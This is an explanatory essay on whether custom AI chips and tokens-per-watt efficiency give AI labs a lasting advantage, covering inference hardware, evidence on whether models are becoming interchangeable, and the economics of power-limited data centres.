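# Custom AI chips, tokens per watt and lasting competitive advantage

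## The argument and the background it needs

A custom AI chip is a processor that one company designs, usually with a partner, for its own AI work. Google started more than a decade ago with its TPU (tensor processing unit). Amazon, Microsoft and Meta followed, and OpenAI unveiled its first, Jalapeño, in June 2026. All of these chips are accelerators, which do the large matrix calculations in AI far faster than an ordinary computer processor can. The most common accelerator is the GPU, a programmable chip that was first used for computer graphics and can run many kinds of parallel work. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs that AI companies use. These are called merchant chips because Nvidia sells them to any buyer.

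Companies design their own chips partly to cut costs and to depend less on Nvidia. Some people make a larger claim, that these chips will become the lasting source of advantage among AI companies. Laid out in steps, the argument goes:

1. Models become interchangeable. Customers come to see the leading models as near enough the same, so price decides between them.
2. The cheapest producer of tokens then wins. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes.)
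3. Electricity limits output. No company can get as much power as it could use.
4. A chip built for the workload yields more tokens per watt than a general-purpose one.
5. Rivals cannot soon copy the chip or buy its equal.

If all five hold, the company that owns the chip keeps its advantage.

### Who makes the argument

The argument's advocates tend to argue for parts of it, and they have commercial interests in the subject. Raghuram and Wang (2026) make the most direct case for premises 3 and 4 in *How to Win the Largest Market in AI*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They argue that people pay for flexible machines while a kind of computing is new and changeable, but that a machine that does only that job becomes worth building once the work is very large and has stopped changing much. Graphics moved off the general-purpose processor in this way, and so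 did internet traffic, which now runs through dedicated switch chips. Raghuram and Wang think that inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, has reached the same point. Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, roughly 300 times as many as two years earlier. They call tokens per watt "the real currency of inference" because, in their view, power now holds data centres back more than money does, so every watt that a GPU uses on unused flexibility is lost output.

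The same essay announces a16z's backing of Etched, a start-up that builds inference systems, so the firm profits if buyers accept its argument. Etched also fits the five-step argument badly, because it plans to sell to AI labs and cloud companies that have no chip team of their own. If it succeeds, any lab can order an efficient inference chip, and premise 5 fails for the labs even if premise 4 is true. The advantage Raghuram and Wang describe belongs to the chip vendor. They also wrote in July that customers could rent a TPU but not buy one, which was out of date within months. In October, Google Cloud's chief executive said that customers could now have TPU systems in their own data centres (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

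OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, comes closest to the conclusion. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, describes data centres, chips, models and products as one system, an example of vertical integration, in which one company owns several successive stages of production. She argues that each gain pays for the next, and calls the result a "compounding advantage". Her essay came out on the day OpenAI published Jalapeño's first measured results, which put it ahead of the commercial systems in the comparison, and a company that spends as much as OpenAI has a strong incentive to persuade people that its costs will fall. But Friar also names ten outside companies that supply OpenAI with chips, computing or energy, including Nvidia, AMD and Amazon's cloud business. She says OpenAI keeps so many because different suppliers lead on different measures and "the frontier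 keeps moving", which is hard to reconcile with premise 5.

Gavin Baker, a technology investor, defends Premise 2 most plainly. In an interview from about the end of 2025, transcribed on Versolexis, he calls AI the first case in his career where being the low-cost producer has mattered in technology. He points out that Apple does not owe its value to making the cheapest phones. His example is Google, which he thought was then producing tokens more cheaply than anyone. A company in that position can sell at a loss that its rivals cannot bear. At a margin of minus 30%, it spends $1.30 for every dollar it takes in, while a rival with 50% higher costs has to spend $1.95 to match the price. Rivals that depend on investors' money then struggle to raise more.

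Computing costs are large enough to matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Baker does not conclude that custom chips win, though. He expected companies using Nvidia's GB300, a later version of its Blackwell GPU, to replace Google as the cheapest producers, especially if they ran the hardware themselves and paid no other company's margin. He expected Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, to widen the gap, and said he would be surprised to see many custom chips besides Google's and Amazon's. Baker is an investor and may own shares that rise or fall with such forecasts. On his account, a single generation of chips can change which producer is cheapest, and the new leader can be one that uses merchant chips.

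Neither Friar nor Raghuram and Wang defend the remaining premise, premise 1. Friar's essay counts against it, because she gives an OpenAI model's record score on a coding index as a reason for customers to choose that model.

### What the chip does when a model answers

A language model consists of numbers called weights, which take up hundreds of gigabytes in a leading model. To answer a request, the accelerator turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer.

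The work has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. Thousands of tokens pass through the same weights together, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic with each weight it fetches from memory, and its speed is limited by how fast it can do that arithmetic. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on all those before it. The chip has to read the weights again for every new token and does only a couple of simple operations on each byte, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for memory. In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake uses the engineers' term "memory wall" for the underlying problem, which is that computing power has grown exponentially while the rate at which chips can read memory has not kept up.

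The chip also needs the conversation so far. To avoid reprocessing all the earlier text for each new token, it stores intermediate results for every token it has already handled. Engineers call this store the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds. Each user's request has its own cache, which grows with every token, and the chip reads all of it to produce the next token.

Batching is the standard remedy for slow decode. The chip serves many users in step, so each reading of the weights yields one token for every user. To illustrate the gain with invented round numbers, suppose a model has 400 gigabytes of weights, the machine can read 40,000 gigabytes a second, and reading memory is the only limit.

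| Users served together | KV cache per user | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 GB | 402 GB | about 100 | about 100 |
| 50 | 2 GB | 500 GB | 80 | 4,000 |
| 200 | 2 GB | 800 GB | 50 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 20 GB | 1,400 GB | about 29 | about 1,430 |

Going from one user to 200 raises total output a hundredfold and halves each user's speed. That speed is called interactivity, and operators constantly trade it against output. Raghuram and Wang count this trade as a weakness of GPUs, because coding agents that work in quick loops need fast answers. The last row has the same 50 users with ten times as much stored context. Output falls by almost two-thirds because the machine now spends most of its time reading KV caches, which users in a batch don't share. Real systems are more complicated (many large models use only part of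 their weights for any one token), but the pattern holds, and it explains why chip designers care so much about memory.

### GPUs and custom chips

An Nvidia GPU has many small programmable cores, more than a hundred per package in recent generations, that together run thousands of threads at once. Developers program them using CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The same chip can train a model, answer requests, render graphics or simulate the weather. To support this range of programs, Nvidia devotes part of the chip to scheduling circuits and several layers of on-chip memory that keep the cores busy.

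Google's TPU is less flexible. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes its core as a "systolic array", a grid of thousands of arithmetic units. The chip reads a number from memory once and passes it from unit to unit, and each unit adds its part to a running result, so the chip doesn't have to access memory at every step. Software called a compiler translates the program for the hardware and works out how to fit the calculation to the chip. This design suits models that consist mostly of matrix arithmetic.

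The two designs are more alike than they sound. Nvidia has put special matrix units into its GPUs since 2017, so a modern GPU is already partly specialised. Peake cites the first TPU as having 29 times the inference throughput of an ordinary processor and 80 times its energy efficiency, but that is an old result, and a present-day GPU is much harder to beat than an ordinary processor was.

The remaining difference is that Nvidia has to design for thousands of buyers, while Google or OpenAI can start from the models it expects to run. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) gives the standard example of an off-the-shelf chip, which may have slightly more or less memory than a model needs. The operator has paid for any extra memory that sits idle, and a shortage means fewer users fit in a batch. Co-design, in which engineers design the chip and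 the model to fit each other, aims to remove such mismatches.

Few companies do all of this alone. Baker compares Google's role in the TPU to an architect's and Broadcom's to a builder's. Broadcom, a chip company, turns the design into something a factory can make and deals with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. OpenAI also worked with Broadcom to develop Jalapeño.

### Why tokens per watt are tokens per joule

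Engineers measure a chip's speed in tokens per second and its power in watts, and one watt is one joule of energy per second. When they divide the first by the second, the seconds cancel:

(tokens ÷ second) ÷ (joules ÷ second) = tokens ÷ joule

"Tokens per watt", short for tokens per second per watt, measures how much text a machine produces per unit of energy. A rack that draws 100 kilowatts and generates 500,000 tokens a second produces five tokens per joule. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site could generate 500 million tokens a second if all its power reached the racks. A chip with twice the tokens per joule would double the site's output without a new power line. Premises 3 and 4 depend on each other here, because with unlimited electricity a company with a less efficient chip could plug in more of them.

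The figure means little without the corresponding interactivity. In the example above, the same machine generated about 100 tokens a second for one user and 10,000 a second in total for 200 users. If it drew the same power in both cases, it generated a hundred times as many tokens per joule when serving 200 users.

The amount of useful work done per token also varies. Friar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model with the record coding score, used 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. If both models used the same energy per token, Sol would save as much energy as a switch to a chip that produces about 2.2 times as many tokens per joule (1 ÷ 0.46). But larger models use more energy per token, so the true gain could be much smaller or zero. A company that compares only chips will miss any such gain.

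### Who has which chip

Google and Amazon are furthest along in custom AI chips. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counted nearly 100 TPU customers in November, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Peake. Liu, in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, credits Google and Amazon with success over many years but reports only that Meta and Microsoft have developed their own chips. Microsoft planned to rely more on its own chips, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025).

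OpenAI intends to install Jalapeño at gigawatt scale over several generations. The chip cannot take over all of OpenAI's work because it isn't designed for training. In August, Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reported that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, was still counting on Nvidia and AMD as well.

Anthropic has only begun designing its own chips. It confirmed in August that it was hiring a chip team, and The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers* reported that the company said it would keep using hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. By November the team had 15 people, who use Claude in the design work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026).

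| Company | Chip | Maker | Use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google, with Broadcom and, more recently, MediaTek | Training and running its Gemini models; customers' work | Sixth and seventh generations generally available; four eighth-generation systems "coming soon" (Google Cloud, November) |
| Amazon | Trainium | Amazon | Training and running models, including Claude | In large-scale use; among the chips in Anthropic's October prospectus (Forlini) |
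| Microsoft | Maia | Microsoft, with Broadcom | AI work in its Azure cloud | Has its own designs (Axios, August); planned in late 2025 to rely on them more (Fortune) |
| Meta | MTIA | Meta | Ranking and recommending content, in its early generations | Has developed its own chips (Liu, summer) |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | OpenAI, with Broadcom | Inference only, for OpenAI itself | A limited number of systems in 2026, more in 2027; second generation in development; not for sale (Axios, August) |
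| Anthropic | No name yet | Anthropic; early talks with Samsung about manufacture | Running Claude faster and more efficiently | Early design work, with no public timeline (The Standard, August) |

Dependence on its suppliers gives Anthropic a reason to want its own chip, largely apart from any gain in tokens per watt. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of its computing and also compete with it. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that these companies could put their own needs first. For now, Anthropic spreads its work over four makers' chips, using software that took years to build.

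A reader can test each of the five premises without settling the others. For instance, prices and performance are evidence about whether models are growing alike, while a fair measurement of tokens per joule requires running chips side by side. The conclusion, however, needs all five premises. If one lab's model is plainly better, its customers will pay for a less efficient chip, and if a rival can order an equally good chip, the owner's lead lasts only until that chip is delivered. Someone who thinks the premises are independent and gives each an 80% chance should give all five together only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Even if some of the premises are false, a custom chip might still save its owner a great deal of money.

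## Checking whether models are becoming interchangeable

In 1883, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand worked out what happens to sellers when buyers choose between their products on price alone. Economists call the result Bertrand competition.

Suppose two companies sell an identical model, and a million tokens cost one of them $1.00 to produce and the other $0.60. Each can take every customer by slightly undercutting the other, so the price falls until it reaches $1.00, where the first company has to stop or lose money on each sale. The second then charges just under $1.00, serves everyone and keeps about $0.40 per million tokens. If both companies had costs of $0.60, the price would fall to $0.60 and neither would earn anything towards the cost of training the model.

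In a market where models are interchangeable, a company profits only if its costs are lower than its rivals', and its profit per unit is the gap between its costs and those of the next-cheapest rival. Baker's claim that low-cost producers will win in AI relies on this logic.

The example assumes that the cheaper company can serve everybody. If it runs out of electricity before then, the more expensive company can sell to the remaining customers and has no reason to lower its price to $1.00. Premise 3 therefore weakens premise 2. While every producer is short of power, none of them gains much by cutting prices, and a more efficient chip pays off because its owner can sell more tokens.

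The example also assumes identical models. Suppose the higher-cost company's model is better, and customers would pay $0.50 more per million tokens for it. The rival can't cut its price below $0.60 without losing money, so the higher-cost company can charge almost $1.10, win all the customers and make nearly $0.10. Any quality lead worth more than $0.40 outweighs the $0.40 cost lead, so Premise 1 holds only where customers value the differences between models at less than the gap in costs.

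### Why Narayanan and Kapur expect the profit elsewhere

In *Up the Stack* (July 2026), Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur accept that models are becoming a commodity but reject the conclusion of the chip argument. They compare six industries that needed huge investment before they could sell much: railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and airlines. In four of them, the builders created a great deal of value but kept little of it. During the fibre boom of the late 1990s, telecoms companies expanded capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices then crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically make net margins of 2–4%, often less than their cost of capital.

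Cloud computing and chip manufacturing were the exceptions. Cloud companies made leaving expensive through long spending commitments, charges for moving data out and services that customers come to depend on. TSMC gained a near-monopoly in making the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur infer that infrastructure earns good margins for long only if customers can't easily leave or have nowhere else to go.

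They then compare the sale of inference with Bertrand's conditions and find an unusually close match:

- At least three companies have stayed at the frontier with models that behave alike, and hundreds of public benchmarks let customers see this.
- The companies have similar costs, because research ideas spread quickly and everyone adopts them.
- A data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, so nobody has the local monopoly that some railways had.
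- Companies can change prices freely, and the cheaper models just below the frontier make collusion very unlikely.
- Customers can switch with little effort, helped by software that routes requests to any provider.

They calculate that higher volume would not be enough for sellers to recover their investment. They start from an estimate that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Earning that back in five years at a 5% net margin would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world's GDP.

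A company could escape thin profits by monopolising the frontier, which Narayanan and Kapur think unlikely, or by selling a product built on its model that customers find hard to replace, which they expect the labs to do. An assistant used in a company for a year accumulates the company's documents, habits and settings, which the customer would lose by switching, even to an equally good model. Employees also get used to one product and may lose the skill of working without it. Narayanan and Kapur concede that Microsoft and Google already have the customer relationships this strategy needs, and that big buyers may insist on being able to leave. They also report an objection from their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar, who blames the thin profits of railways and utilities more on regulation than on competition.

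Narayanan and Kapur's second condition is the weak point for the chip argument. They support it mostly with evidence about training methods and assert, without evidence, that inference costs are even more alike. In the two-seller example, the seller with lower costs earns $0.40, but it would earn nothing if costs were equal. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst note from the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) says Google has the lowest costs among the labs because it runs its models on its own TPUs and pays no outside chipmaker's margin. If he is right and the lead lasts, Google would profit even if models were perfect commodities. TSMC, which Narayanan and Kapur treat as an exception, shows that hardware can earn lasting margins when rivals can't match it.

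### How far behind the open models are

Some developers publish their models' weights, so any hosting company can run and sell the same model. Once an open-weight model is good enough for a job, sellers start competing on price for that job. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is roughly how long a lab has something that nobody else can offer.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In May 2026 it found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had not closed since October 2025, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of around three months. The lag is longer in some specialised fields. In the autumn of 2026 the best open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and about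 seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity.

These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, and a customer's own work is more like a private test.

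Results for the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest open model of the summer, show how close strong models are in performance. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but beat Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Fable 5, on only 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so Kimi K3 would probably do worse on a neutral selection.

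An open model can take business even when it lags behind the best models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They contrast these models with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that alarmed investors in January 2025 but that, in their view, nobody used for valuable work. A buyer has little reason to pay for this winter's best model if last winter's could already do the task.

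### What falling prices show

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Its data run from April 2023 to March 2025, so they don't cover the models now on sale. According to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in early 2023, and by early 2026 open models matched its score on a test of PhD-level science questions for under $0.10. Dubach compares the AI labs to the American steel companies that gave up their cheapest products to small mills and then lost the better ones too.

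Falling prices are weak evidence for premise 1, though, because technical progress also lowers prices, even in markets with a dominant seller. For decades the price of a given amount of computing fell while Intel earned high margins on its newest processors. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives a somewhat more useful comparison. Prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, or about 47% and 36% a year, so competition seems to be strongest among the cheapest models.

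A better test is whether equally good models sell at the same price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, and checks many of its findings against Microsoft's Azure cloud. Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet their share of tokens always stayed below 30%. In Bertrand's market, the more expensive seller would have sold nothing. Some closed models had no open equal, which explains part of the difference in usage, but such a large discount should still have attracted more buyers if benchmarks captured everything buyers cared about.

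The discount is also smaller among the best open models. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model. The newest open models are expensive to run because they are so large (Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights).

Demirer and colleagues also compared companies that host the same open model, where Bertrand's theory ought to work best. They estimated that a 10% price cut raised a host's volume by only slightly more than 10%, whereas under Bertrand's assumptions it would have brought in the whole market. The estimate covers day-to-day price changes, and customers may respond more over several months. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability. But if customers don't all move for a lower price when the weights are identical, they are unlikely to do so between an OpenAI model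 and an Anthropic one.

### Whether customers switch

Dubach says changing models takes only two lines of code, because most providers accept requests in the same format. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the ten leading models in December had existed ten months earlier.

Yet Demirer and colleagues also found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their work to one. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, its mid-sized model, the usage came mainly from older versions of Sonnet and hardly at all from rivals. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers are probably less loyal than most. They seemed to switch readily for a better model, but much less so for a cheaper one.

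### Why some buyers pay ten times as much

Rolfes collected list prices in July 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $4.25 per million output tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro $12, Claude Opus 4.8 $25 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's limited-release flagship, $50. Top prices have since changed, but the premium remains. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at $40. It also sells a version that runs 2.5 times as fast at double the price, so speed, which depends heavily on the chip, carries its own premium. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) calls the model considerably cheaper than its predecessor. Mowshowitz thinks it is worth having for hard, long or complex tasks but not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most others.

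Rolfes explains the premium by counting the cost of a finished task instead of the cost of a token. He takes a task that uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt. A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and each failure costs the buyer *F* in wasted staff time:

cost per finished task = (token cost per attempt + *F* × (1 − *p*)) ÷ *p*

He sets *F* at $17, which is about ten minutes of a worker's time.

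| Model | Token cost per attempt | Assumed success rate | Cost per task if failures are free | Cost per task at $17 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.60 | 90% | $0.67 | $2.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.26 | 88% | $0.30 | $2.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | $0.13 | 75% | $0.17 | $5.83 |

The cheapest model becomes the most expensive once the cost of failures is included. Rolfes assumed the success rates rather than measuring them, so the table shows when a premium makes sense, but not whether Opus is worth one. At a 90% success rate, Gemini would finish the task for $2.18, less than any other model.

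The same formula gives the value of a cheaper chip. If Anthropic halved the price of Opus, the buyer's cost would fall from $2.56 to $2.22, the same saving as raising the success rate from 90% to a little under 92%. When mistakes are expensive, a lab can gain as much from a slightly more reliable model as from a chip that halves the cost of its tokens. If failures are free, only the token price matters, and the cheaper chip is worth much more.

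### Models that tie on an index and differ at work

The leading closed models score almost the same on Epoch's index. In late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as tied for first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166. The scores aren't precise enough to separate models this close. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164. The overall scores also hide differences between models. In Lee's breakdown, Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

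Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades each result against the requirements it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had each met 65% of the requirements, matching their tie on the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested their successors, which also roughly tied on the index. This time Fable 5.2 finished 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%. None of the six models in that test reached the employee standard.

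This is the best evidence against premise 1, because it compares two models that a buyer would treat as equal based on benchmark scores. The evidence is narrow, though, since the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic gained its entire lead in a single release, and OpenAI might erase it just as quickly.

Other tests rank the models differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a SemiAnalysis benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. Their ranking probably differs from Epoch's because the mix of tasks is different. The best model for one buyer may therefore be the wrong one for another, which would not happen with a commodity.

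Models differ even more on paid freelance work. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI output with a professional's work on projects such as architecture, animation and web apps. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. A client accepts or rejects a whole project, so a modest difference in ability can double the number of projects a model completes.

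Buyers have paid for such differences. Dubach put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $14 billion in early 2026, Rolfes put it at $47 billion in July, and Cloutier and colleagues put it at more than $65 billion in August. Throughout, Anthropic charged some of the highest prices in the market, even as open models improved. Part of this revenue growth may reflect a shortage of computing power, which lets every seller keep its prices up. SemiAnalysis thinks the shortage will keep the labs' margins high, while Narayanan and Kapur consider it temporary. They also expect differences between models to shrink once large training runs stop producing big improvements. Until then, a lab has to keep spending to stay ahead. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending was growing fourfold a year.

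### Where price decides and where it doesn't

Hosting open-weight models comes closest to being a commodity. More than 20 companies sell some of the same models, and none can offer better weights. Simple tasks come next. Demirer and colleagues found that developers use much weaker models for translation and role-play than for programming, and Rolfes puts drafting and internal search in the same group because mistakes there do little harm. Any recent model will do for these tasks, and premise 1 holds.

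As of December 2026, models are not interchangeable for programming, security work and long agent tasks. Customers there pay several times the lowest price, the best model depends on the job, and a single release can change which model leads. Consumer chat fits neither this pattern nor that of a market with interchangeable models. Most people pay a flat subscription or nothing, so they never see a token price, and habit matters a great deal. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back.

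Rolfes estimates that reliability-sensitive work accounts for slightly more than half of what enterprises spend on agents, while other work accounts for most of the volume. If so, premise 1 is true of most tokens but less than half of the spending.

A cheaper chip would help sellers in both parts of the market, but those charging low prices need it more. Rolfes estimates that a frontier model costs $6–8 per million output tokens to serve. He applies the $7 midpoint to every model, which is probably too high for small ones. At that cost, a seller charging $6 would lose $1 per million tokens, and a chip that halved the serving cost would give it a profit of $2.50. At Fable 5.2's price of $40, the same chip would raise Anthropic's gross profit from $33 to $36.50, or about 11%. The seller charging $6 needs the chip to stay in business, while Anthropic could forgo the extra $3.50 and still earn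 far more per token.

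## Working out what a watt is worth

A better chip can make each token cheaper, and it can also let a site with a fixed power supply sell more tokens. Premise 3, that electricity limits output, concerns the extra sales, which follow from one multiplication:

yearly revenue = power × tokens per joule × seconds of use × price per token

If one kilowatt of chips produces 10,000 tokens a second, or 10 tokens per joule, and customers keep the chips busy for 70% of the year, they run for about 22 million seconds and produce about 220 billion tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, near the bottom of the market, those tokens would bring in about $22,000 a year. Chips with twice the tokens per joule would double that revenue, and so would a model good enough to sell at $0.20 per million tokens.

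The power in the formula is the power that reaches the chips. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* warns that cooling and other losses can leave only about 60% of a site's electricity for useful AI work. Nvidia sells software to recover the lost power. Well-run sites lose much less, and the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that the best large sites draw 1.1 to 1.2 watts for every watt their computers use.

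### Why the electricity bill matters little

At 10,000 tokens a second per kilowatt, one kilowatt-hour of electricity produces 36 million tokens. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the energy and economics of AI, puts the US industrial price of electricity at 7–8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 8 cents, the power for a million tokens costs about $0.002, roughly 2% of even the $0.10 price above.

Large models that answer quickly produce far fewer tokens per kilowatt. At 100 tokens a second per kilowatt, a hundredth of the rate above, electricity costs $0.22 per million tokens. That is still only about 3% of the $7 per million tokens that Rolfes estimates for serving a frontier model.

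AI hardware costs much more than the electricity it uses. *The Joule Point* (2026), a study of the most energy-efficient way to run AI chips, considers a $12,000 A100, an older Nvidia GPU. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the card would have to run for about 43 years before its electricity cost as much as the card did. In *GTC 2026 recap*, Lockwood (2026) estimates that a gigawatt of GPUs uses about $850 million of electricity a year at the rate he thinks Microsoft pays. Nvidia claimed in its pitch that a gigawatt of its Blackwell GPUs would earn $30 billion a year.

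At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an inefficient chip raises its owner's costs only slightly. Tokens per watt become decisive only when a company can't get more power at any ordinary price.

### Choosing between two chips

Suppose an operator can buy chip A, which produces 1.2 units of output and draws 1.4 kilowatts, or chip B, which produces 1.0 unit and draws 0.7 kilowatts, where a unit is a fixed number of tokens per year. Each chip costs $7,000 a year before power. On that cost, chip A gives 20% more output per dollar, but chip B gives 67% more output per watt.

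To compare them on one scale, the operator needs a dollar value, *V*, for having one kilowatt for a year. The full cost of a unit is then:

chip A: (7,000 + 1.4*V*) ÷ 1.2

chip B: 7,000 + 0.7*V*

The two are equal when 7,000 + 1.4*V* = 8,400 + 0.84*V*, which gives *V* = $2,500.

| Value of a kilowatt-year | Cost per unit, chip A | Cost per unit, chip B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | $6,650 | $7,490 | A |
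| $2,500 | $8,750 | $8,750 | Tie |
| $5,000 | $11,667 | $10,500 | B |
| $10,000 | $17,500 | $14,000 | B |

Economists call *V* the shadow price of power, meaning what one more kilowatt would be worth to this operator, whatever the utility charges. Ordinary electricity costs about $700 per kilowatt-year (8,760 hours at 8 cents), so an operator that can get all the power it wants should buy chip A, the less efficient one. Chip B is the better buy only where power is scarce enough to be worth more than three and a half times that.

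Rising electricity prices are unlikely to close that gap, because power would have to cost about 28.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to reach $2,500 per kilowatt-year. A Cornell University study estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices in California's southern Bay Area by nearly 20% in 2025, according to *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026). A 20% rise from 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add only about $140 per kilowatt-year.

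The shadow price also depends on what the tokens sell for. A site with 1,400 kilowatts can hold 1,000 of chip A, producing 1,200 units, or 2,000 of chip B, producing 2,000 units, with the same electricity bill either way. If a unit sells for $10,000, chip A leaves $5 million after the cost of the chips and chip B leaves $6 million. If a unit sells for $8,000, chip A leaves $2.6 million and chip B only $2 million, because with chip B the owner has paid for twice as many chips and earns little on each.

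So an operator with no power to spare may still be right to buy the less efficient chip if the operator's margins are thin. This puts premises 1 and 3 in tension. If competition between interchangeable models drove prices down towards cost, a scarce kilowatt would lose much of its value, and a more efficient chip would be worth less too. A shortage that affects every seller would probably keep prices from falling that far, but it also weakens premise 2, as the two-seller example showed.

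### Buildings and power limits

Besides electricity, each additional watt adds to the cost of a site's cooling, wiring and building. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, therefore argues that an inefficient chip would be too expensive even if it were free. In a keynote that Nvidia (2026) published as a transcript, he put the cost of an empty one-gigawatt site at about $40 billion, spread over 15 years. That is nearly $2,700 per kilowatt-year before electricity, which would make chip B the better choice even with no power shortage.

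Huang's figure looks much too high. The IEA puts the cost of a leading AI site at $40–50 billion per gigawatt with the computers included, so an empty one has to cost far less. Lockwood uses a Microsoft site to estimate about $10 billion per gigawatt. He treats that as the total cost, but it is so far below the IEA's range that it probably leaves out most of the chips. Over 15 years, $10 billion comes to about $670 per kilowatt-year. Adding $700 for electricity gives about $1,370, which again favors chip A. Interest at ordinary rates would narrow the gap but not close it.

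An operator short of power can also get more tokens per watt from the chips it already uses by running them below full power, because a GPU's speed then falls by a smaller percentage than its power use. According to *The Joule Point*, a one-megawatt supply serves about 50% more requests when spread over about 5,500 A100s, each running at its most efficient point, than when it runs 2,500 of them at 400 watts each.

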